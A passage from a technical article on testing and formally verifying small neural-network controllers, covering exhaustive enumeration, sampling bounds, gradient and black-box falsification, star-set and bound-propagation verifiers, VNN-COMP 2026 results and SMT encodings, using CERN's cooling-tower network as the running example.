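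| Three temperatures, steps of 0.01 | 261,372,201 | 3.2 days | 4.4 minutes |
| Three unrestricted 16-bit integers | 2.8 × 10^14 | 9,400 years | 8.9 years |

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues rated the scalability of testing as "very low" because a small increase in the number of inputs or their values would make it infeasible. They are right that the number of tests grows quickly. In one day, their harness could cover four inputs of 51 values each, and the faster loop could cover six, so a thousandfold speed-up adds only two inputs. But their slow harness makes testing look more limited than it is, and both changes in the middle rows of the table are easily feasible.

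The rating also doesn't cover larger networks. The time per test grows only in proportion to the arithmetic in one pass, so a network with 100 times as many multiplications takes at most about 100 times as long to test. Exhaustive testing may therefore remain practical for a controller with a few coarse inputs, even if its network is too large for other methods.

### Rounding the inputs to make enumeration possible

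Many controllers receive their inputs as floating-point numbers, which are too numerous to enumerate. There are about 2.6 million 32-bit values between 20 and 25 alone. The engineer can reduce the number of possible values by quantising the inputs, or rounding each one to a fixed grid before it enters the network. The rounding has to stay in the deployed controller, because the proof covers only the network with rounded inputs.

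*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) applies exhaustive testing to aircraft collision avoidance. Jia and Rinard trained two networks to reproduce a lookup table with five inputs, and rounded every input to the nearest value in the table. The inputs had 32, 41, 41, 4 and 4 values, which gives 860,672 combinations. Running all of them took 0.384 seconds for the network with five layers of 50 neurons and 0.866 seconds for the one with seven layers of 100.

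The larger network needs about 61,000 multiplications per pass, nearly 250 times as many as CERN's, yet each input took about a microsecond. Jia and Rinard passed the inputs to the network in large batches, which spread the overhead of each call over many inputs. They report using one processor core, but about 60 billion multiplications a second seems too many for one core of that processor, so some of the work may have run in parallel. Even at a tenth of the speed, the whole test would take under nine seconds.

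They also compared enumeration with ReluVal, a network verifier, on one safety property. ReluVal took 0.6 seconds on the smaller network and 171 seconds on the larger one. Enumeration took 0.002 seconds on each, because only 60 grid points lay in the property's input range. These times are not directly comparable, because ReluVal had to cover every real-valued input in the range, while enumeration checked only the grid points, which is enough for a controller that rounds its inputs to them.

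A reading inside the range can round to a grid point outside it, and the test has to include that point. Jia and Rinard's definition includes such points, but their experiment appears to omit them. Their property covers angles from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the grid has a point about every 0.157 radians. A reading of −0.4 rounds to −0.471, which is outside the range and so not among the 60 points they describe.

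Quantisation also makes the controller less precise. Rounding to the nearest tenth of a degree changes a temperature by up to 0.05 degrees, which the control engineer can compare with the accuracy of the sensor. Jia and Rinard recommend the method when the application tolerates the rounding and the grid is small enough to enumerate. A slow process with three temperature inputs looks like a good candidate.

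### What a random sample can guarantee

When the grid is too large, the engineer can test a random sample. Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of the inputs, weighted by how often the sampling procedure draws them. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If all n tests pass, the failure rate is at most 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 passes, the bound is 0.1 per cent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons for operations that have had no complications so far, provided they have been performed more than 30 times.

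The bound does not rule out a rare dangerous input. If exactly one of the 273,921 cooling-tower combinations were dangerous, a uniform random sample of 10,000 would miss it about 96 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of finding it would require about 820,000 random tests, three times the number needed to test every combination once.

A low failure rate per test can also mean frequent failures in operation. A PLC with a 100-millisecond cycle runs the network 864,000 times a day. It would take 300,000 passed tests to support a failure rate of one in 100,000, and that rate still allows about nine failures a day on average. The failures would probably cluster, because water temperature changes slowly and a plant that reaches a dangerous combination of inputs may stay there for thousands of cycles.

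The sampling distribution matters just as much. If the engineer draws inputs from a mild year's records, the bound gives little information about how the network behaves in a heatwave. Successive steps of one simulation are also not independent, so the rule does not apply directly to results such as the 16,000 simulated evaluations in which the chemical-reactor network broke no limit. The bound is most useful for requirements that tolerate occasional failures, such as a limit on wasted energy.

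### Searching with gradients

Falsification uses the result of each test to choose the next one. In their 2025 review, Fink and colleagues rate this kind of search as the most scalable of six verification methods, but only for finding counterexamples.

The engineer first turns the property into a number s(x) that is negative exactly when x is a counterexample. Consider the lower limit on fan speed in ventilation mode. Let v(x) be the speed, a(x) the network's score for ventilation, and b(x) the higher of the other two scores. Then

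s(x) = max(v(x) − 0.6, b(x) − a(x)).

This is negative only if the speed is below 60 per cent and ventilation has the highest score.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common gradient-based search, then works as follows:

1. Pick a starting input in the permitted range.
2. Compute the gradient of s, which shows how s changes with a small change in each input.
3. Move each input a fixed step in the direction that lowers s.
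4. If an input has left its range, set it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Run the network. If s is negative, report a counterexample. Otherwise return to step 2.
6. After a set number of steps, start again from another input.

The property y ≤ 0.9 is false for the two-neuron network on the range [−0.5, 1], and here s = 0.9 − y. From x = 0.3 with a step of 0.25, the search moves to 0.55, 0.80 and then 1.05, which step 4 reduces to 1. At x = 1, y is also 1, so the search has found a counterexample. From x = −0.2, the search moves left to −0.45 and then stops at the edge, −0.5, where y is 0.5. Every small move from there makes y smaller, so the search is stuck until it restarts from a positive value.

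The search can also stall where the gradient is zero, for example when all the ReLUs in a layer are inactive. Rounding the inputs causes the same problem, because a small change in a reading usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The engineer can let the search treat temperatures as continuous, then round each candidate to the nearest tenth and run it through the network again.

### Searching without gradients

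Black-box search uses only inputs and outputs, so it can test the PLC program itself and works with any activation function. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes a sampling-based black-box search that found counterexamples orders of magnitude faster than the verifiers of the time. The paper recommends running the search first and leaving the unresolved properties to a complete method.

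*BoxRL-NNV* (2025) describes another black-box tool. It starts with Latin hypercube sampling. For 100 points, this means dividing each input's range into 100 equal slices and placing one point in each slice. The tool runs the network on these points, searches the most promising regions for the highest and lowest outputs, and uses the SMT solver Z3 to check the estimated output range against the property.

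SobolBox has a similar design. According to Ladner and colleagues, it first spreads points evenly with a Sobol sequence and checks them for counterexamples. If it finds none, it starts from the most extreme outputs and uses two optimisers to find more extreme ones. One is a particle swarm, a group of points that move towards the best positions found so far, and the other refines a single point locally. SobolBox then searches around the resulting extremes and compares the estimated output range with the property.

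A "holds" answer from SobolBox is not a proof, because it is based only on the outputs from the tested inputs, and the true range may be wider. If those outputs are fan speeds between 62 and 98 per cent, the network might still produce 55 per cent for an input between the tested points.

### How far simple search got in 2026

SobolBox and a second simple tool, SuperSimple, entered VNN-COMP 2026. SuperSimple runs PGD first. If that finds no counterexample, it tries once to prove the property by calculating bounds on the outputs, without dividing the problem into smaller parts. Konstantin Kaulen built it as a baseline to show how much a non-expert could achieve with modest computing power.

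SuperSimple, a simple search tool, came ninth of 13 tools in the main track. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner (1,007 against 1,182) but only 27 per cent as many proofs (544 against 1,982). It also gave 14 incorrect results, all on a benchmark designed to test verifiers. SobolBox came twelfth with 355 counterexamples, though it entered fewer than half of the benchmarks.

The number of inputs affected the two tools differently:

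| Benchmark | Inputs | Counterexamples found by the winner | SuperSimple | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| cersyve (control certificates) | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 30 | 662 | 662 | 203 |

Black-box sampling did slightly better than gradients with five inputs, but with 30 inputs it missed more than two thirds of the counterexamples, while PGD, a gradient method, found them all. The cooling-tower network has three inputs, so either method should work. On the cersyve benchmark, both tools refuted all six false properties but proved none of the six true ones.

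SobolBox's "holds" answers were usually right. It answered all 32 queries correctly on a benchmark with two inputs and all 60 on one with four, but it gave two incorrect answers on an image-generation benchmark with five inputs. The winning tool found 12 counterexamples on that benchmark and SobolBox found ten, so SobolBox most likely answered "holds" for the other two. An engineer can use a "holds" answer to decide what to try to prove next, but not as evidence in a safety case.

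### Searching through the real preprocessing

A counterexample is valid only if the plant could produce it. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search can go badly wrong when it ignores the steps before the network.

Crystal collimators are bent crystals that steer stray particles from the LHC beam into an absorber. They work only within a narrow range of angles. To find this range, operators rotate the crystal while two monitors record particle losses. A neural network classifies each stretch of the recording by whether the crystal is channelling particles properly, partially or not at all. The researchers wanted to know whether realistic noise could change the classification.

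Before a recording reaches the network, the software normalises each monitor's values separately by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, the values 1, 2, 3 become −1, 0, 1. The software then adds zeros at the front to bring every recording to the same length. A search that works directly on the normalised values might change the last one in this example to 1.1. The mean would then no longer be zero, so no recording could produce that input. The search might also change the added zeros, which noise in a recording cannot affect.

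The researchers therefore included the normalisation and padding in the calculation that the search differentiates, so the gradient passes back through every step and the search can change the original signal. They also limited the noise to a realistic form, with one part shared by both monitors and a smaller part specific to each.

They measured robust accuracy, the share of 296 test recordings for which the search failed to change the classification. A naive search on the normalised values gave 9.5 per cent. This rose to 76.7 per cent when the researchers passed its supposed counterexamples through the real preprocessing and checked the noise limits. The search that included the preprocessing gave 79.4 per cent both before and after the check. Anyone who trusted the naive result would have rejected the network because of signals that could not occur.

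The higher figure is still optimistic, because the search may have missed counterexamples. The same kind of attack in a second software library gave 83.8 per cent, so the result depends partly on the tool. Training the network further on counterexamples raised robust accuracy from 79.4 to 86.2 per cent at this noise level, and from 39.2 to 57.8 per cent at twice that level. Accuracy on undisturbed recordings rose from 93.9 to 94.3 per cent.

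Operators look at a sequence of classifications as the crystal turns, so a single wrong one may not mislead them. In a trial on one recording, the researchers found a small disturbance that changed the result from proper to partial channelling across consecutive windows, so requiring several matching classifications would not have caught the error.

Fink and colleagues relied on search because many verifiers cannot handle a mean and standard deviation that depend on the input. The printed cooling-tower code only divides each reading by a constant, and a verifier can treat that division as another linear step if the program performs it in real numbers.

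## Proving properties with a dedicated neural network verifier

A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. A network verifier can determine whether one exists because it calculates with whole sets of inputs at once. Nnenum, the verifier in the CERN study, does this by path enumeration. Today's leading tools calculate bounds on the output and divide the problem only where those bounds are too loose.

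### Path enumeration with star sets

Nnenum stores a set of values as a star set, which has a centre c, a matrix V and a list of linear constraints on a vector of variables a:

{ c + V a : C a ≤ d }

For the cooling tower, a can consist of the three temperatures. The constraints keep each temperature within its permitted range, so the set starts as a box.

A linear layer with weights W and biases b changes the centre c to Wc + b and the matrix V to WV, and leaves the constraints unchanged. This step is exact and takes little computation. The variables still represent the original temperatures, so the tool can trace any point in a later layer back to the input that produced it.

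At a ReLU layer, the tool takes the neurons one at a time:

1. It finds the lowest and highest values that the neuron's input z can take on the set. Each is a linear program, the problem of minimising or maximising a linear formula under linear constraints, which standard solvers handle quickly.
2. If z is never negative, the ReLU is always active and the set stays as it is.
3. If z is never positive, the ReLU is always inactive and the tool replaces that value with zero.
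4. Otherwise the tool splits the set. One part gains the constraint z ≥ 0 and keeps the value, and the other gains z ≤ 0 and has the value replaced with zero.

A tool can save time in step 1 by using rougher bounds, but it may then split a set unnecessarily. In that case, one of the two parts is empty because its constraints contradict each other. The tool detects this by solving a linear program and discards that part.

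After the last layer, each remaining piece has a single linear formula for the output. The tool adds the negation of the property to each piece's constraints and checks whether any values satisfy them all. A solution is a counterexample, already expressed as an input. If no piece has a solution, the property holds.

In the two-neuron network, a is the input x, which lies between −1 and 1. The first ReLU receives x, which can have either sign, so the tool splits the set at zero. Where x ≥ 0, the second ReLU receives −x, which is never positive, so it outputs 0 and y = x. Where x ≤ 0, the second ReLU is always active and y = −x. The tool therefore examines two pieces instead of all four conceivable combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The query y > 1 has no solution in either piece, which proves y ≤ 1.

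### How many pieces the cooling-tower network can have

The cooling-tower network's three inputs rule out most of its 4.3 billion conceivable ReLU combinations. Within one piece, the value entering each ReLU of the next layer is a linear formula in the three temperatures, so it equals zero on a plane. Eight planes divide three-dimensional space into at most

1 + 8 + 28 + 56 = 93

regions, where the terms count the ways to choose none, one, two or three of the eight planes. Each of the four layers can therefore cut a piece into at most 93 smaller ones, which gives a ceiling of 93^4, or about 75 million.

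The real number is usually far lower than the maximum, which would require all eight planes to cross inside every piece, however small the earlier layers had made it. Most planes miss a small piece, so the tool doesn't have to split it along them.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that nnenum took less than a second per property on this network. However, they found counterexamples for all three kinds of property they gave it. A tool can stop at the first counterexample, but a proof has to cover every piece, so these times mostly show how quickly nnenum refutes a property.

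The difference can be large. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tool that also visits linear pieces one by one, and applies it to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. For two properties, the tool identified the violating networks after visiting a single piece of each. For a third, it needed up to 10,000 pieces for most of the violating networks.

### Saving splits by over-approximation

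A tool can avoid a split by replacing the ReLU with a simpler shape that contains it. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then the output h = ReLU(z) satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. Adding them to the star set avoids splitting it, but the set now includes outputs that the network can't produce. If this enlarged set satisfies the property, the property holds for the network. If it doesn't, the violation may lie in the added part, so the result is "unknown".

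*NNV* (2020) measures this trade-off on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. For one safety property, exact star sets settled all 45 cases in 1,371 seconds, with 42 proofs and three counterexamples. The approximate method, which uses a single enlarged star set, proved 29 cases in 52 seconds. For another property, the exact method settled all 45 cases in 470 seconds, and the approximate method proved 32 in 19 seconds. Zonotopes need even less computation. A zonotope is a star set whose only constraints are a separate range for each variable, so a tool can bound it without solving linear programs. The zonotope method proved two cases of the first property and one of the second.

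Nnenum combines these shapes. It passes a set through the rest of the network with an over-approximation, and if that proves the property, it doesn't split the set. Otherwise it splits the set at a ReLU and tries again on the smaller parts. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), nnenum's developers describe several levels of abstraction of this kind. The tool remains complete because it can always fall back on exact splitting.

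Published run times suggest that combining exact analysis with over-approximation speeds up verification. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), exact star-set analysis of one ACAS Xu property did not finish within 48 hours on three networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that nnenum verified all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a standard laptop. The implementations also differ in other ways, so over-approximation may not account for the whole gap.

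### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Bound propagation carries only upper and lower limits through the network, instead of sets. In its simplest form, these limits are intervals. In the two-neuron network, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 1], and y = h1 + h2 lies in [0, 2]. The upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove the property. The interval calculation treats h1 and h2 as independent, although h1 reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h2 only at x = −1.

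Splitting on the sign of x restores the connection between h1 and h2, so two interval calculations are enough to prove the property. For x in [0, 1], h1 lies in [0, 1] and h2 is zero, so y ≤ 1. For x in [−1, 0], h1 is zero and h2 lies in [0, 1], so again y ≤ 1.

A better bound makes the split unnecessary. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper side of the triangle becomes ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applying it to both neurons gives

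y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x terms cancel because the bounds are formulas in x instead of plain numbers. This is the idea behind CROWN, the family of methods that α,β-CROWN builds on.

The tool can choose the slope of each neuron's lower bound, because ReLU(z) ≥ s·z for any slope s between 0 and 1. With slopes s1 and s2 for the two neurons, y ≥ (s1 − s2)x. Every choice gives a sound bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. Slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1, whereas equal slopes give y ≥ 0, the true minimum. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes, which the tool adjusts by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

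When the bounds are still too loose, the tool uses branch and bound:

1. Calculate bounds on the output for the current part of the problem.
2. If they prove the property there, discard that part. If a concrete input violates the property, report it and stop.
3. Otherwise split the part in two and return to step 1 for each half.

The split can halve the range of an input or fix one ReLU as active or inactive. Halving every input's range gives eight boxes for three temperatures but 2^3072 for 3,072 pixel values. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

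Splitting on a ReLU adds a constraint that the tool has to use when it computes bounds. Suppose it has fixed the first neuron of the small network as active, so that x ≥ 0 and h1 = x. Since h2 is never negative, y ≥ x. If the tool still uses the original range of x, it gets y ≥ −1. Because x ≥ 0, it can subtract βx for any multiplier β ≥ 0 (the β in the tool's name) and still have a valid lower bound, y ≥ x − βx. Setting β = 1 gives y ≥ 0.

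Path enumeration splits whenever a ReLU could be either active or inactive, unless an over-approximation has already proved the property. Branch and bound starts with bounds on the network's outputs and splits only to tighten them. Computing these bounds reduces to matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many parts of the problem at once. Nnenum runs on CPUs and relies on linear programs.

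*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the search for counterexamples in branch and bound. As in gradient search, s(x) is a safety margin that is negative at a counterexample. A positive lower limit on s proves the property. Most tools use PGD to look for a negative value. *E-Globe* solves an exact nonlinear problem instead, and found much smaller margins than PGD did on image classifiers. It can run until the lower and upper limits on the worst-case margin differ by at most a chosen ε. An engineer then learns how large that margin is, which is more useful than learning only that the property holds.

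### How the tools compared in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report that the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chose between GPU machines and one with 64 virtual processors. A correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and a timeout earned zero. The best tool on each benchmark then received a score of 100 and the others received a proportion of that, so a benchmark with 12 instances counted as much as one with 1,080.

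| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of the instances and nnenum 41 per cent. Part of nnenum's low place among the 13 tools comes from its narrow range, since it took part in only 13 of the 24 benchmarks. On two of those it solved everything, as the winner did. One of the two tests a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft.

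Vibecheck comes from the same group as nnenum. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using mostly the Opus 4.8 model. Vibecheck combines star sets, zonotopes, bound propagation and a GPU-based branch and bound. It solved more than twice as many instances as nnenum and gave no incorrect results. That is strong test evidence for such a new program, but it does not prove that the code is sound.

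For CERN, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues chose nnenum because it was simple and they considered it the best fully open-source verifier in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). They also tried two other verifiers, α,β-CROWN and VeriNet, but gave up on both because of compatibility and reproducibility problems. Kaulen and colleagues report that nnenum ranked sixth of seven by 2025.

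Licences restrict the choice of verifier. Vibecheck uses Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, and α,β-CROWN needs it for certain benchmarks. PyRAT is closed-source but free for academic research. Nnenum can run without commercial software.

### Incorrect results and hidden counterexamples

A fast verifier is of little use in a safety case if its proofs are wrong. Ladner and colleagues count these incorrect results in the main track:

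| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v, Bright | 0 |

These counts include false proofs, but also cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. Agate's developer, for instance, blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. An engineer can detect that kind of error by running the network on the reported input, but a false proof comes with no input to check.

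Of nnenum's 58 incorrect results, 54 came from safeNLP, the benchmark of sentence classifiers. The published totals don't show how many were false proofs. The penalties removed nearly all of nnenum's points on that benchmark, but without any penalties it would still have come eleventh. Two of the other four errors matter more for control, because one occurred on ACAS Xu and the other on cersyve, the benchmark of safety certificates. On cersyve, nnenum proved none of the six true properties.

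The table can also include undetected false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a "holds" result counts as wrong only if some tool supplies a valid counterexample. On ViT, a benchmark of image classifiers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and no other tool more than 111. The benchmark's designers had filtered out instances for which they could find a counterexample, so no tool contradicted ACT's results and it received full marks. On another benchmark, which had eight false properties, ACT found one counterexample and received seven penalties, so its 200 ViT proofs need independent confirmation.

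*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this problem by planting counterexamples. It trains each network to give the wrong answer on certain inputs chosen in advance and to answer correctly and robustly almost everywhere else, so that a gradient search is unlikely to find the planted inputs. Most verifiers begin with such a search. When it fails, the verifier has to start its actual proof procedure, and any "holds" it then returns is certainly false. The original collection has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples.

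In the 2025 competition, every SoundnessBench instance had a counterexample, so a developer could know without any verification that "holds" was wrong. The 2026 version mixed true and false properties in 60 instances on two networks:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
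| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

PyRAT and CORA left most of the false properties unresolved, as a sound tool should when it can't find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result in the main track came from this benchmark, which its team had proposed.

Nnenum has no result on SoundnessBench, but it did enter SAT ReLU, another benchmark with known answers, whose networks encode random logical formulas. It solved 31 of the 100 instances and made no errors. This is only modest evidence of its soundness, because just three of those answers were proofs. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that users would no longer have to trust the verifier.

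### ACAS Xu, the benchmark closest to control

ACAS Xu is the benchmark most like an industrial controller. Its 45 networks replace a large lookup table, much as CERN's cooling-tower network replaces a predictive controller. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, while CERN's has fewer than 300 parameters.

The benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 queries. In the original experiments, the times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per query:

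| Tool | Proved (of 139) | Refuted (of 47) | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 0 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 0 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 0 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 3 |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 0 |

Nnenum did much better here than in the overall ranking, and it proved every true property. Its incorrect result was on a false property that α,β-CROWN refuted in half a second. It was also slower than PyRAT on the harder queries. On the first 45 queries, all of which test true properties, PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each and nnenum took 1.0 to 77.5 seconds, though PyRAT had a GPU.

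These results are better evidence about proofs for the cooling tower than CERN's own times. By the same counting argument as before, a layer of 50 neurons with five inputs can cut a piece into about 2.4 million smaller ones. Six layers can therefore produce at most about 10^38 pieces, compared with 75 million for CERN's network. Several verifiers prove properties of these larger networks in seconds, so they should easily be able to prove limits on the output of CERN's network.

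### What makes a network hard to verify

Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that exact analysis of a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that no known method is fast on every network, and they name excessive run time as the main practical problem. The number of parameters doesn't predict that time well.

One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and PyRAT proved 15 of its 18 properties. Another tests the stability of a drone controller whose network has only 275 parameters and six inputs, according to Ladner and colleagues. PyRAT proved none of that benchmark's 68 true properties, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any. The image queries were probably easier because some of them change only a few pixels of one picture, which leaves most ReLUs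 in a fixed state, while the stability queries cover a wide region of the drone's possible states.

The number of inputs limits how many pieces a tool can divide the problem into. If the cooling-tower network had a fourth input, each layer could cut a piece into 163 parts instead of 93, and the maximum would rise from 75 million pieces to 706 million. With eight or more inputs, the counting argument gives no saving over 2^32. Even large networks are manageable when they have few inputs. Nnenum solved all 60 queries about the taxiing controller, which has four inputs and about 203,000 parameters. It gave correct answers to 78 per cent of the queries on safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs but only about 4,000 parameters.

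The number of unstable ReLUs also matters. A ReLU is unstable if it can be either active or inactive somewhere in the input set being checked. Stable ReLUs add almost no work, because the tool treats them as linear. A network with few inputs can still be hard to verify if it has very many ReLUs. The two-input networks in the TLLVerifyBench benchmark have up to 67 million parameters, and nnenum solved only 14 of 32 instances.

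Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in difficulty. Suppose the value z entering a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is stable and returns z. A programmer could replace it with

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

which also equals z but contains two unstable ReLUs. The ReluSplitter benchmark uses rewritings of this general kind to make old problems harder without changing the networks' behaviour. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances, but PyRAT solved 94 and Bright 82. Narrowing the input range has the opposite effect, because more ReLUs then keep a fixed state. An engineer who gets a timeout can therefore divide the temperature ranges into smaller boxes and verify each one separately.

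How a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. In ordinary training, the network only has to give good answers on individual examples. Certified training calculates bounds on the network's outputs over a box of inputs around each example, and penalises the network when those bounds permit a wrong answer. The resulting weights tend to give tighter bounds, which makes verification easier.

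Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark for the 2026 competition covers six image classifiers trained this way. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. For one architecture, 6.6 per cent of the runs timed out when the network was trained and tested for pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range, but only 1.3 per cent did when it was trained and tested for changes of up to 8/255. The tool probably finished more often in the second case because training for larger changes constrains the weights more strongly.

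Verification became easier, but accuracy on unchanged images fell from 83.5 to 57.2 per cent between these settings. The cooling-tower network is small enough that its engineers probably don't need certified training to make proofs feasible. Certified training becomes worth considering if a later version has many more inputs or neurons, provided that they check how closely the retrained network still follows the predictive controller.

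## Encoding the network for an SMT solver

Writing a network as a formula for an SMT solver takes more work than giving a file to a network verifier, but the formula can express almost any condition on the inputs and outputs.

### How the solver searches

A typical SMT solver combines two programs. A SAT solver handles true-or-false choices, and a theory solver handles the arithmetic. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, describe how the two work together:

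1. The solver replaces each arithmetic condition, such as x ≥ 0, with a true-or-false variable.
2. The SAT solver chooses a value for one variable and fills in any others that follow by logic alone.
3. The theory solver checks whether numbers exist that satisfy all the conditions chosen so far. For linear conditions, this is a linear program.
4. If such numbers exist, the search returns to step 2. Once every choice is made, the numbers are a solution.
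5. If none exist, the solver works out which choices caused the contradiction, adds a rule that forbids them in combination, and goes back to an earlier choice.
6. If a contradiction remains and there is no choice left to undo, the formula has no solution.

Step 5 is conflict learning. Suppose a network has 32 ReLUs, and the solver finds that the third and the seventh cannot both be active. It adds a rule that excludes a quarter of the 4.3 billion combinations. Without this rule, the solver could meet the same contradiction again for every setting of the other 30 ReLUs. A rule excludes more combinations when the solver traces the contradiction to fewer ReLUs, and a rule that involves all 32 excludes only one combination.

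### The two-neuron network as a formula

A ReLU with input z and output h becomes a choice between two linear cases:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0).

Both cases include z = 0, which does no harm because h is 0 in either.

Most solvers read SMT-LIB, a standard language in which the operator comes before its arguments. VNN-LIB 1.0 was a subset of it. The two-neuron network and a request for a violation of y ≤ 1 look like this:

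```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const h1 Real)
(declare-const h2 Real)
(declare-const y Real)

(assert (and (>= x (- 1)) (<= x 1)))
(assert (or (and (>= x 0) (= h1 x))
            (and (<= x 0) (= h1 0))))
(assert (or (and (>= (- x) 0) (= h2 (- x)))
            (and (<= (- x) 0) (= h2 0))))
(assert (= y (+ h1 h2)))
(assert (> y 1))
(check-sat)
```

The first line tells the solver to expect linear arithmetic over real numbers. The two `or` assertions are the ReLUs, and they allow four combinations:

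| First ReLU | Second ReLU | What follows | Why y > 1 is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, so x = 0 and y = 0 | 0 is not above 1 |
| Active | Inactive | x ≥ 0 and y = x | x would have to exceed 1 |
| Inactive | Active | x ≤ 0 and y = −x | x would have to be below −1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, so x = 0 and y = 0 | 0 is not above 1 |

The solver learns from the first two contradictions that the first ReLU cannot be active, and from the other two that this ReLU cannot be inactive. The solver therefore answers `unsat`, which proves y ≤ 1.

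If the last condition is y > 0.9 instead, the solver returns `sat`, because the second row permits 0.9 < x ≤ 1 and the third permits −1 ≤ x < −0.9. The solver can also print a solution, such as x = 0.95, h1 = 0.95, h2 = 0 and y = 0.95. The engineer needs only x, because running the network on it reproduces the other values.

### Which numbers the solver uses

A solution over the real numbers may be an input that the controller never receives. If the controller accepts x only in steps of 0.1, then 0.95 cannot occur. Rounding the solution to a permitted input doesn't always give a counterexample. If the solver had returned 0.92, the nearest permitted input would be 0.9, where y is exactly 0.9 and the property holds.

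The engineer can build the steps into the formula by declaring an integer k and requiring x = k/10. This leaves only two violations, k = 10 and k = −10. The cooling-tower temperatures arrive in whole tenths, so the same encoding would suit them.

| Numbers in the formula | What a proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Real inputs, real arithmetic | Every temperature in the range | Rounding inside the network |
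| Inputs in tenths, real arithmetic | The 273,921 possible readings | Rounding inside the network |
| Inputs in tenths, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic | The same readings, with rounding | Differences in the order of operations or in library functions |

Z3 supports all three. The floating-point version is usually much slower because the solver has to represent each addition and multiplication as operations on individual bits.

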